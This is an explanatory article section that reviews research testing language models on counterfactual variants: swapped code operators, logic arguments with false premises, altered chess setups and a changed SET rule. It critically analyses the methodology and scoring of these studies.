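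| Programs | Median lines | Median steps to run | Default | Swap | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 19 | 20 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Translated | 106 | 180 | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Fuzzer-generated | 794 | 190 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

On the fuzzer's programs, Gemini lost 43 points under the swap and 20 under the replacement. GPT-5-mini fell from 51% to 14% under the swap and 23% under the replacement. Gemini followed the swapped rules on almost all the short programs, but could not do so reliably when there was more to keep track of.

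The fuzzer's code is much denser than the translated programs, which probably matters more than the number of steps. In the one program that the paper prints, a single condition contains eight operators that the swap affects, and a mistake with any of them can lead to the wrong branch. The translated programs take almost as many steps to run as the fuzzer's, but Gemini still got 85% of them right under the swap.

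The scoring exaggerates the collapse somewhat, because one wrong variable is enough to fail a program. In an average program from the fuzzer, Gemini got 94% of the variables right by default, 53% under the swap and 85% under the replacement. The unfamiliar symbols therefore lowered this share by only 9 points, while the swap lowered it by 41.

In the benchmark's hardest task, a model must write a complete record of a program's execution, with every rule and every intermediate value. Only four models got any of the human-written programs right. Gemini scored highest, with 25% by default and 25% under each of the two changes with the K rules. Gemini failed on three quarters of the programs even under the usual rules, so the lack of a drop applies only to the quarter it could already handle, which were probably the simplest.

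### Predicting whether a program will fail

Some of the same researchers suspected that these tasks were too demanding to reveal what the models could do. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, a model only has to decide whether a C\* program will run without an error and, if not, which rule describes the error. The researchers made five broken copies of each of 491 working programs. One copy divides by zero, one computes the remainder of a division by zero, one uses a variable that does not exist, and the other two each put a command, `break` or `continue`, outside a loop, where it is not allowed. Random guessing scores about 17%.

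The study tested nine open models, and its results seem to contradict those of PLSemanticsBench. On human-written programs, the median drop was 19 points under the swap and 32 points under the replacement, so unfamiliar symbols appear to be harder for models than conflicting ones. The strongest model, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, showed the opposite pattern. With the K rules, it scored 99% without either change, 77% under the swap and 98% under the replacement.

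The choice of errors explains much of the difference. The swap directly affects only one of the five, division by zero. The programs in this study use the swapped symbols, so a division by zero appears as `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless to anyone who reads the star as multiplication. The other four errors look the same as before, because the swap doesn't change the remainder sign or the keywords. Since each working program has five broken copies, one program in six divides by zero. A model that was otherwise perfect could ignore the swap and still score about 83%.

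None of the strongest models did better than that. In eight cases, a model scored at least 97% on human-written programs by default, and its score fell to between 71% and 81% under the swap. A drop of around 20 points is about what we should expect if these models made no use of the swapped rules, although it is much smaller than Llama's drop of 72. The study's breakdown by type of error supports this reading, since accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap.

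The replacement affects far more of this test. It hides `break` and `continue`, which two of the five errors depend on, and `while`, which a model needs to see where a loop begins and ends. Accuracy fell more on those two errors than on the others. The reversal is therefore probably due more to the researchers' choice of errors than to whether conflict or unfamiliarity is harder in general.

Even so, the study shows that unfamiliar symbols can be hard for a model. When Ministral 3 14B, a model from the French company Mistral, answered directly with the K rules, replacing the symbols lowered its score from 90% to 32%. With a chain of thought, its score fell only from 99% to 91%. The replacement symbols were all single tokens (a star, for example, stood for addition), so the fall to 32% cannot be due to characters that break into several tokens.

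Every score in this study also depends partly on citing the right rule number. Given a five-line program that took a remainder after division by zero, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified the problem but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so it got no credit. The three best models on human-written programs made this kind of mistake fairly rarely. They much more often declared a broken program sound.

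### Rare languages and conflicting ones

Researchers could also test a model in a language that is rare in its training data, such as an esoteric language designed as a joke or puzzle. But a poor score in such a language could have causes other than a conflict between a rule in the prompt and what the model learned in training. The training data may contain few examples of the language, and even simple tasks may take many more steps than they would in Python. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, and a program has to add two numbers by counting one of them down and the other up.

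An invented language can still be familiar to a model. C\* did not exist before PLSemanticsBench, yet GPT-5-mini could run its short programs perfectly without seeing the rules. The symbol replacement comes closer to a test of unfamiliarity, because it changes how the programs look without changing the work they require. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would need to give a model equivalent programs in a common language and a rare one, with similar numbers of steps and no symbols that mean different things in the two.

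Conflicts like those the operator swap creates also occur in real code. Python lets programmers define what a plus sign does to objects of their own types. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* gives the example of a type `X` for which plus means subtraction, so that `X(10) + X(3)` holds the value 7. Few programmers would choose that definition, but many libraries give familiar operators new meanings. A model working on such code has to follow the library's definition even when a line looks like ordinary arithmetic.

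## What happens when an argument starts from false premises?

Wu and colleagues illustrate their logic test with this argument: all corgis are reptiles, and all reptiles are plants, so all corgis are plants. The premises and conclusion are false, but the argument is valid because if the premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true. It would still be valid with any other words in place of corgis, reptiles and plants, because validity depends only on the argument's form (all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C).

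An argument can also be invalid even though everything in it is believable. For example, "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" is invalid because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. A model that checked only whether the conclusion was true would wrongly reject the corgi argument and wrongly accept the one about roses.

Tests with false premises change only the facts and keep the rules of inference, whereas ThonPy and C\* changed the rules for working out an answer. A general procedure for deduction does not depend on whether the premises are true, so false premises should not affect it. It is also easier to argue that the true and false versions of an argument are equally difficult than it was to argue this for different number bases, because the two versions can have exactly the same form.

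### Content effects in people and models

A content effect occurs when the believability of an argument's statements changes judgments of its validity. Psychologists first found it in people. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) cites 1983 work by Evans, Barston and Pollard, who showed that a believable conclusion often sways people's judgments of syllogisms. A syllogism is an argument, like the one about corgis, with two premises and a conclusion that relate three classes of things.

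Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues looked for the same bias in language models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, which they released in 2022 and published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), they found the bias in syllogisms and in the Wason selection task. In the Wason task, a person sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and has to decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". People usually find this hard, but do much better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age.

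A content effect in a model shows that something other than the argument's form influenced the model's judgment. It does not necessarily show that the model has stored the answers, because people show the same effect on arguments they have never seen before.

### Eighty-one arguments rewritten by hand

Wu and colleagues used FOLIO, a dataset of arguments in everyday English whose premises mostly agree with common sense. The model reads the premises and decides whether a conclusion is necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. Making premises false automatically is difficult, so one researcher rewrote 81 problems by hand and another checked them. For both the original and rewritten problems, the prompt told the model to assume no common sense or world knowledge beyond the premises.

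With a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 98.8% on the original problems (80 of 81) and 82.7% on the rewritten ones (67 of 81), a drop of 16 points. If guessing among the three answers would score 33%, GPT-4 kept about 75% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 34% when running ThonPy programs. With only 81 problems, the lower score has a sampling error of about eight points either way.

In the comprehension check, the model had to choose which of two sentences was definitely true given the premises, for example "All corgis are reptiles" or "All corgis are mammals". The correct sentence was already in the prompt, so a model could pass by copying it. As in ThonPy, passing the check does not show that a model would apply the change consistently over several steps.

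Wu and colleagues chose the 81 problems by taking every FOLIO problem in which GPT-4 judged all the premises true and its judgment of the conclusion matched the correct answer. If the correct answer was "necessarily true", for example, GPT-4 also had to judge the conclusion true in the real world. This gave them the default condition they wanted, one that agreed with common sense. But it also meant that GPT-4 could have scored 100% on the original problems by ignoring the premises and repeating its real-world judgment of each conclusion.

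The default score is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could deduce anything, and the drop is hard to interpret. Suppose GPT-4 deduced the right answer 83% of the time in both conditions and otherwise answered from its beliefs. It would score 100% on the original problems, because its beliefs would always give the correct answer. On the rewritten ones, its beliefs could give the wrong answer, so its score could fall as low as 83%. GPT-4's actual scores were almost exactly these. The whole drop could therefore have come from the problems it could not work out, with no change in its ability to deduce.

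### Belief and accuracy across FOLIO

A second analysis avoids the selection by using 1,204 FOLIO problems without rewriting any of them. Wu and colleagues asked each model whether it considered each premise and conclusion true, false or uncertain. They then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how various features of a problem change the odds of a correct answer. In simplified form, the model they fitted was

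log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × number of premises + b₂ × share true + b₃ × share false + b₄ × share uncertain + b₅ × match,

where p is the probability that the model answers correctly. The last feature, match, is 1 if the model's belief about the conclusion agrees with the correct answer and 0 if it does not.

All the models did better when they judged more of the premises true and when their belief about the conclusion matched the answer, and worse when they judged more premises false or uncertain. Most of these relationships were statistically significant. If a model attended only to an argument's form, its beliefs should not help predict whether it answers correctly.

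The regression covers far more problems than the rewriting test, but it compares different arguments with each other. FOLIO's uncertain premises include statements about invented people, such as whether John's cooking is popular at a party. Problems with such premises might be harder for reasons unrelated to belief, and the regression adjusts only for the number of premises. The rewriting test avoids this weakness by comparing matched versions of the same argument. Both analyses point the same way, so belief very probably did affect the models' answers, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much.

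### Turning headphones back into dogs

The rewritten problems may also have been too easy, because a model could undo the substitution, as in the earlier example of dogs and headphones. In the corgi argument, it would have to replace "reptiles" with "mammals" and "plants" with "animals". The premises would then be true, and so would the conclusion that all corgis are animals.

A model that took this shortcut could benefit from its beliefs again, even if it had never seen the original problem. The shortcut could therefore have made the 16-point drop smaller, while the way the problems were selected probably made it larger.

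Nonsense words would help separate these influences. "All blickets are daxes, and all daxes are wugs, so all blickets are wugs" has the same form as the corgi argument, but nobody has beliefs about blickets. Comparing results on the nonsense version with results on the believable version would show how much belief helps, and comparing them with results on the absurd version would show how much it hurts.

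Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, made this kind of comparison by replacing the nouns in syllogisms with random strings. Models were most accurate on believable syllogisms, less accurate on those with random strings and least accurate on unbelievable ones. Scores in C\* usually followed the same order, as conflicting symbols lowered scores more than unfamiliar ones.

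### Eleven models on believable and unbelievable conclusions

In the main part of their study, Joishy and colleagues compare 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six datasets. They created one of these, CounterLogic, which contains 1,800 problems, 200 for each of nine logical forms. They built its statements from ten nested groups such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. "All Siamese cats are cats" is true, and reversing the two classes makes it false. Half of the arguments are valid, and within each logical form, half agree with common knowledge and half conflict with it. The researchers then used GPT-4o to rewrite each argument as an ordinary passage followed by a question.

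One of the nine forms is the disjunctive syllogism, in which one premise gives two options, another rules one out, and the conclusion is the remaining option. An unbelievable example would be "Either all cats are felines or all flowers are daisies. Some cats are not felines. So all flowers are daisies."

Across the six datasets, the models scored 72% on average when the conclusion was believable and 58% when it was not, a gap of 14 points. All the models wrote out a chain of thought and were instructed to ignore whether the premises were true. The gap varied widely between datasets. The table gives averages in per cent, calculated from the scores that Joishy and colleagues report for each of the 11 models. The last column shows the gap after a change to the prompt, called Flag & Reason.

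| Dataset | Believable | Unbelievable | Gap (points) | Gap with Flag & Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Syllogisms | 95.7 | 68.5 | 27 | 11 |
| LogicBench | 81.5 | 63.7 | 18 | 1 |
| FOLIO | 88.5 | 73.1 | 15 | 15 |
| KNOT, implicit conflicts | 32.3 | 19.1 | 13 | 12 |
| CounterLogic | 75.6 | 71.3 | 4 | 3 |
| KNOT, explicit conflicts | 58.9 | 54.7 | 4 | 5 |

Only CounterLogic and Hierarchical Syllogisms came with believability labels. For the other four datasets, the researchers asked the models themselves whether each conclusion was true. The believable and unbelievable problems in those four may therefore differ in ways besides believability, as in the FOLIO regression. KNOT, a dataset of questions about passages that contain false information, had about 15 unbelievable answers for every believable one, so its scores for believable answers are based on few cases.

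The two remaining datasets, which have independent labels, give very different results, 27 points and 4 points. CounterLogic has the more careful design, but many of its conclusions are compound statements, such as "either some cats are not felines or all pines are trees". A model may have no strong belief about such a sentence. The conclusion of a syllogism is a single claim that is obviously true or obviously absurd, so the model's beliefs probably have more influence.

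The gap between syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions also varied widely between models. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, accepted 88% of the valid syllogisms with believable conclusions and only 28% of those with unbelievable ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 97% to 76%. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, showed almost no gap on syllogisms, but each lost about 15 points on FOLIO.

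### Why the gap covers only valid arguments

All the scores in the table come from valid arguments, for which the correct answer is always yes. Belief has the opposite effect on accuracy when an argument is invalid. Suppose a model accepts 90% of believable conclusions and 60% of unbelievable ones, whether or not the argument is valid. On valid arguments, it scores 90% and 60%, a drop of 30 points. On invalid arguments, where the correct answer is no, it scores 10% and 40%, a gain of 30 points. If half the arguments were valid, it would score 50% on both kinds of conclusion and show no drop.

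A 14-point gap therefore does not mean that models reason worse about everything that conflicts with their knowledge. They reject more of the valid arguments whose conclusions seem false. A better measure of this bias is one that Joishy and colleagues also use, the difference in how often a model says yes:

SPD = 100 × [P(yes | believable) − P(yes | unbelievable)].

SPD stands for statistical parity difference, a measure borrowed from research on fairness. The model in the example has an SPD of 30 whether the arguments are valid, invalid or mixed. Most of the models had large positive SPDs on the study's datasets.

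### Negation and longer arguments

Belief affected results on some logical forms in CounterLogic far more than on others. The gap was small for arguments of the form "if p then q; p; so q", but Joishy and colleagues report a gap of about 32 points for the disjunctive syllogism and more than 30 for the destructive dilemma, which also involves negation. They conclude that negation makes it harder for models to set their knowledge aside.

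These figures do not fit well with the average gap of four points on CounterLogic. Two gaps of more than 30 points would alone raise the average across nine equally common forms to about seven points. Either unbelievable content helped the models on some of the other forms, or the two calculations used different sets of problems. Negation may have a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

Longer arguments did not widen the gap. The researchers lengthened an argument by replacing "if p then q" with a chain such as "if p then x; if x then q", and took the result as evidence against the idea that models fail on unfamiliar content because it makes a problem more complex. However, the inserted statements were always true, so a longer chain added steps without adding conflicts with the model's knowledge. In C\*, by contrast, longer programs usually contained more swapped operators.

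### Asking about belief first

Flag & Reason (FaR) uses two messages in the same conversation. The first gives the model only the conclusion and asks whether it is factually correct. The second presents the full argument and asks whether the conclusion follows. Joishy and colleagues report that the method reduced the average gap from 14 points to 7 (the figures in the table give closer to 8) and raised overall accuracy by 4 points.

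GPT-4o improved most clearly. Its score on valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions rose from 76% to nearly 100%. One extra question cannot teach a model logic, so GPT-4o must already have been able to judge these arguments but sometimes failed to do so. GPT-4's ten attempts at each ThonPy program suggested something similar.

The researchers attribute the improvement to the model recognizing the conflict and then setting its knowledge aside. A simpler explanation is that the first message makes the second one clearer. CounterLogic's questions deliberately omit phrases such as "in this context". In one example, the passage states that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. The question is whether any cars aren't vehicles. The correct answer is yes, because the passage implies that not all cars are vehicles. A small DeepSeek model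 repeatedly answered no, but it answered yes when "cars" and "vehicles" were swapped. It may have taken the question to be about real cars. Once a model has answered a question about the real world, it is clearer that the next one is about the passage.

Asking for both steps in one message did not help. Either explanation could account for that, since separate messages keep the two questions apart.

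In some cases, FaR also had little effect or lowered accuracy. On FOLIO, the gap stayed at 15 points. Qwen 2.5 7B still accepted only 46% of the valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, and Llama 3.1 8B's overall accuracy on syllogisms fell from 96% to 84%. Unclear questions probably don't explain all of these smaller models' errors.

### Overriding one fact and keeping the rest

In the tests so far, a model can safely ignore everything it has learned about the world. Hypothetical questions outside logic exercises rarely allow this. For example, if Paris were in Italy, the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy. To work this out, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

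Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this combination with yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The prompt asked the model to assume that one event causes another and then asked about a possible further effect. Guessing would score 50%. They compared four kinds of assumption:

| Assumption | Example | Question | Approximate result |
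|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with what the model knows | Heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts what it knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | Close to 50% |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

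The results are for GPT-4o, with and without a chain of thought, and for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, raised GPT-4o's score on new information to about 90% but made little difference when the assumption contradicted the model's knowledge.

Yamin and colleagues describe answers that switch between the stored fact and the assumed one. This explains a score near 50% better than the models ignoring the assumption would. If their stored knowledge always led to the wrong answer, models that ignored the assumption would score 0%.

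The questions may explain part of the failure. One example is whether heavy rain helps cacti grow if it makes deserts expand. The intended answer is presumably yes, because larger deserts have room for more cacti. But a reasonable person might say no, because a cactus can rot in heavy rain, and nothing in the prompt rules this out. The prompt for direct answers even invited the model to extrapolate beyond the information given. Because some of these questions arguably have two correct answers, GPT-5's poor score is weaker evidence of a failure to reason than it would be on syllogisms like the corgi arguments, which have only one.

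To remove such ambiguity, Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an artificial world of entities and relations. The models first memorized individual facts, each linking one entity to another, and learned to combine two facts to reach a third. The researchers then fine-tuned them on questions that began with a changed fact. In real-world terms, the questions were of three kinds:

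- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? The change affects the first step, and the model has to recall the second.
- If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The change affects the second step, so the model has to recall the first before it can tell that the change matters.
- If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? The change is irrelevant.

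The models soon learned to repeat the last entity in the changed fact. This gives the right answer to the second question ("Italy") but the wrong answer to the third ("Canada"). They never did well on irrelevant changes, even though these made up a third of the training examples. The models quickly reached 100% when fine-tuned on a different task, in which they wrote out the steps between ordinary facts, so further training did not simply erase what they knew.

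When the researchers instead mixed the altered questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100% on all three kinds of question. A model of this type can therefore learn to override one fact selectively, at least in a very simple world, but it did not learn this from fine-tuning afterwards.

The small models relied too much on the prompt, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 struggled mainly when the prompt contradicted their knowledge. Yamin and colleagues suggest that commercial models have trouble adopting a false assumption because developers train them to stick to the facts. This is plausible, but they did not compare a commercial model before and after such training.

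### Syllogisms in 2026

Belief still affected most of the models tested in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (December 2025). In 2026, SemEval, an annual workshop where teams build systems for the same language tasks, held a competition on content effects. It covered 12 languages (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*), and some versions of the task added irrelevant premises as distractors.

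The basic version of the competition used 960 English syllogisms. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes them as balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. The competition's score rewarded both high accuracy and a small content effect. This design avoids the limitation of testing only valid arguments, because a system that accepts believable conclusions does badly on two of the four groups.

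Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score of 100 on this version by using a lookup table instead of a language model to decide whether each syllogism was valid. A syllogism has three statements, each of one of four types (all, no, some, or some are not), and its three classes can appear in four arrangements. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible forms, of which traditional logic counts 24 as valid. Their system identified each syllogism's form, using a language model where simple text patterns were not enough, and checked whether it was in a table of the 24. The table lists only forms, so the believability of the statements cannot affect the verdict.

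Other teams also tried to separate form from content. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) translates each sentence into a logical formula and passes the formulas to Prover9, a program that proves theorems. Shaikh and colleagues instead trained a smaller language model on artificial syllogisms and penalized it when plausibility influenced its answers.

The perfect score shows that a language model can help recover an argument's form well enough for a table to judge the argument, but not that the model would judge it correctly by itself. The paper on the UFAL-CUNI system cites earlier work in which models had learned reasoning mechanisms that did not depend on content but were entangled with knowledge of the world.

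### False premises and changed rules of inference

The arguments above have false premises, but "all", "or" and "not" keep their usual meanings. The closest match to an operator swap in code would be an argument in which a logical word changes its meaning. Suppose a prompt swaps the meanings of "and" and "or". Then "the lamp is on" would follow from "the lamp is on or the door is open", but not from "the lamp is on and the door is open".

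Nothing in these sentences is hard to believe, so a drop in score would have to come from the changed words or the extra work of keeping track of them, not from a content effect. The operator swap in C\* exchanged the symbols for "and" and "or" along with four other pairs, so the score for a whole program does not show which exchange caused an error.

As with ThonPy, a fair test would have to leave out problems whose answers stay the same after the swap. An argument with one premise that uses only "and", "or" and "not" is valid after the swap exactly when the original is valid with its premise and conclusion reversed. "P and Q, so P" is valid, but "P, so P and Q" is not, so the swap makes the first argument invalid. "P and Q, so Q and P" is valid in both directions, so a model could ignore the swap and still get it right.

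A model could undo this swap by exchanging the two words, just as it could exchange plus and minus. A deeper change is also possible, because logicians disagree about one of the rules for syllogisms. In traditional logic, "all unicorns have horns" implies that some unicorns have horns, because a statement about all unicorns presupposes that unicorns exist. In modern logic it does not, so the inference is invalid. Of the 24 forms that are valid in traditional logic, only 15 are valid in modern logic without an added premise that the things in question exist.

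CounterLogic follows the traditional rule when it counts "all cats are dogs, so some cats are dogs" as valid. A researcher could state either rule in the prompt and score models only on the nine forms whose validity depends on which rule applies. This would change the rule of inference while keeping the sentences and facts the same. Both rules appear in logic textbooks, so both are probably in a model's training data.

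## What happens when the rules or starting position of a game change?

A game has a short, complete list of rules, so a researcher who changes one can work out exactly which moves become legal and which become illegal. A chess move also isn't true or false, so beliefs about the world cannot interfere as they did with the arguments about corgis. A model's training on ordinary games can still interfere, because nearly all the chess games in its training data began from the same arrangement of pieces.

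### Three kinds of change

A researcher can move a board game's pieces to new starting squares and keep the rules the same. Much of the model's training data about openings then no longer applies. A researcher can also change a rule, such as which cards form a winning combination. Both changes produce counterfactual variants.

Giving a model a strange position from ordinary chess is a different kind of test, because the rules are unchanged and the prompt announces no change. A model that does badly has failed to apply familiar rules to an unfamiliar case, which is little evidence of whether it could replace those rules with others. Its lower score is therefore not a drop in the sense used so far.

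### Knights and bishops trade places

Wu and colleagues changed the starting position of chess by swapping each side's knights and bishops. White's knights start on the squares c1 and f1 instead of b1 and g1, and its bishops start on b1 and g1 instead of c1 and f1, where the letter gives the column and the number the row. This is one of the 960 starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, so a model may have read about a few games that began this way.

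In chess notation, N stands for a knight, and the square after it is where the knight goes. A knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side. The opening move Nf3 is legal in normal chess because the knight on g1 can reach f3. After the swap, the knights start on c1 and f1, and neither can reach f3, so the move is illegal. The opening move Ne3 is illegal in normal chess because the knights on b1 and g1 cannot reach e3, but it is legal after the swap because the knight on f1 can.

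The task was to judge whether an opening of four moves, two by each side, was legal. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. An algorithm generated them, and the prompt specified that an opening did not have to be good, so a model probably could not answer most questions by recalling famous openings. It could still have learned which squares each piece usually reaches early in a game, and that knowledge works only from the usual starting position.

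With a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored 87.8% from the usual starting position and 53.6% after the swap, keeping about 10% of its advantage over guessing, which would score 50%. With 400 openings, the lower score has a sampling error of about five points either way, so it is not clearly better than guessing. When GPT-4 answered directly, its score fell from 73.8% to 50.0%. The other three models scored between 48% and 60% even in normal chess, so they had little advantage over guessing to lose.

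GPT-4 answered all 120 comprehension check questions correctly when asked where the knights and bishops start. To do so, it only had to recall the usual squares and swap them, as the prompt described. Asking where the knight on f1 could go on its first move would have been closer to testing the skill that the main task requires.

### What would a model that ignored the swap score?

According to Wu and colleagues, each opening is legal in one of the two setups and illegal in the other. If so, a model that ignored the swap would give the same answers as on the usual board, and would be wrong wherever it had been right. GPT-4 was right 87.8% of the time on the usual board, so it would probably have scored about 12% if it had ignored the swap. A score of 53.6% would then suggest that GPT-4 applied neither setup consistently.

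However, the one swapped-board opening that Wu and colleagues print does not fit this prediction. In 1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5, "Nfe2" means that the knight from column f goes to e2. This move is illegal after the swap because the knight is on f1, diagonally next to e2. It is also illegal on the usual board, where there is no knight in column f. A model that ignored the swap would therefore still correctly answer "no".

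The paper's example for normal chess, 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5, uses the same squares. The researchers apparently generated each opening as a series of squares and then added the letter of the piece that stood there. Moving from f1 to e2 is legal for the bishop in normal chess and illegal for the knight after the swap, which matches the paper's description. But the written move given to the model, "Nfe2", is illegal in both versions.

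If the other openings follow this pattern, a model that ignored the swap would label almost all of them illegal. It would be right about the 200 illegal openings and wrong about nearly all the 200 legal ones, and score about 50%. GPT-4 and Claude both scored exactly 50.0% when they answered directly, which is also the score for giving the same answer to every question. So although GPT-4 passed the check on the swap, it may have judged the openings almost entirely by the usual board.

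A model that tried to undo the swap by exchanging the letters would instead score about 12%. It would turn "Nfe2" back into "Be2", find that move legal and wrongly answer "yes". This shortcut could work for dogs and headphones, since the two words play the same part in the argument, but it fails in chess because knights and bishops move differently.

All of this is based on a single printed example. The responses that Wu and colleagues released would show whether GPT-4 ignored the swap, since a model that did so should have answered "no" almost every time. Until someone counts those answers, the chess result shows that GPT-4 could not judge whether moves were legal from the new starting position, but not what it did instead.

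### A new rule in SET

In the card game SET, each card has four attributes (number, colour, shape and shading), each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every attribute, their values are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues laid out boards of 12 cards that contained exactly one set, gave the model two of the set's cards and asked for the third.

In the changed version, colour, shape and shading follow the usual rule, but exactly two of the three cards must have the same number. No set can be valid under both rules, so a model that kept to the old one would score zero. Guessing among the ten remaining cards would score 10%. These are the scores in per cent, on 100 boards:

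| Model | Direct: usual rule | Direct: new rule | Chain of thought: usual rule | Chain of thought: new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 21 | 100 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73 | 4 | 37 | 7 |
| Claude | 55 | 21 | 64 | 35 |
| PaLM-2 | 55 | 17 | 62 | 13 |

In the comprehension check, the model had to say whether three given cards formed a set. GPT-4 with a chain of thought got 96% right under the new rule, so it understood the change. The other models scored between 46% and 78%, which makes their drops harder to interpret. Unlike its chess score, GPT-4's score of 61% on the main task also shows that it often applied the new rule.

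The new rule also gives the model more to do, a difference that Wu and colleagues do not discuss. Take the two cards in the example they print:

- 2, green, oval, open
- 1, green, diamond, solid

Under the usual rule, these two cards determine the third. Both are green, so the third must be green. Their shapes differ, so it must have the remaining shape, a squiggle. For the same reason, it must be striped and have the number 3. A model can work this out without looking at the board.

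Under the new rule, the third card must still be a green striped squiggle, but its number can be 1 or 2, since either would give two cards the same number. If the first two cards both had the number 2, the third could have 1 or 3. There are always two candidates, and the model has to check which is on the board.

A model that applied the new rule perfectly but chose between the candidates without checking the board would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 61%, which is only a little better given a sampling error of about ten points. Much of its 39-point drop could come from failing to check the board rather than from trouble with the rule. If so, most of its wrong answers should name the other candidate, which can be checked in the released responses.

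GPT-4 was poor at searching a board. When Wu and colleagues gave it only one card of the set, it had to find the right pair among 55 possibilities, and it scored 24% under the usual rule. With no cards given, there were 220 possible sets, and it scored 15%. The new rule lowered these scores to 6% and 3%. Its perfect score under the usual rule came from the only version of the task that requires no search. These results do not show how much of the 39-point drop the search explains, because choosing between two known candidates is much easier than finding a pair.

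A rule that still determined the third card would make the comparison fairer. For example, the prompt could say that the third card must have the same number as the first. The answer in the example above would then be the green striped squiggle with the number 2, and the model would not need the board in either condition.

### Unfamiliar positions in ordinary chess

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules and varied how familiar the position was. They used 500 positions of each of three types:

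- Familiar positions are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
- Near-familiar positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, starting from the usual setup, and do not appear in the database.
- Random positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The model received each position as a line of text and had to recommend the best move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, then measured how much the move worsened the player's prospects. The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn. A loss below 10 is about as good as the program's own choice, and a loss well above 100 is a serious blunder. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave every illegal move that maximum.

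The table shows the percentage of illegal moves and the average loss in centipawns. The GPT figures come from moves written as a start and a target square, and the other figures come from moves in standard chess notation, so small differences between companies' models mean little.

| Model | Illegal: familiar | Illegal: near-familiar | Illegal: random | Loss: familiar | Loss: near-familiar | Loss: random |
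|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 | 35 | 434 | 830 |

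Every model did worse as positions became less familiar. In random positions, even the legal moves of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were no better than legal moves picked at random. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning improved on GPT-4o mostly in familiar positions, where the average loss fell by about 70%, compared with 11% in near-familiar positions and 6% in random ones.

Pleiss and colleagues give more weight to the illegal moves than to the quality of play, because a good move may be harder to find in a strange position, while the rules for a legal move are the same in every position. They also cite evidence that people who read chess in an unfamiliar notation become slower but not less accurate.

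### Why so many of the moves were illegal

In 54% of the random positions, the player to move is in check, meaning that the king is under attack, compared with 0.4% of familiar positions and 3.4% of near-familiar ones. Any move that leaves the king under attack is illegal. A model that knew how every piece moves but overlooked checks would therefore look almost perfect in familiar positions and fail in about half of the random ones.

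In one of the random positions, for example, White is in check but has a pawn one step from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 tried to promote the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning tried to capture with a knight. Both moves were illegal because they left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 noticed the check and chose a legal move, but the move gave up a winning position.

Between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves in random positions, depending on the model, occurred in positions with a check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in about 1% of the rest. With some reasoning, it evidently applied most of the rules well in positions it had never seen but had trouble responding to check.

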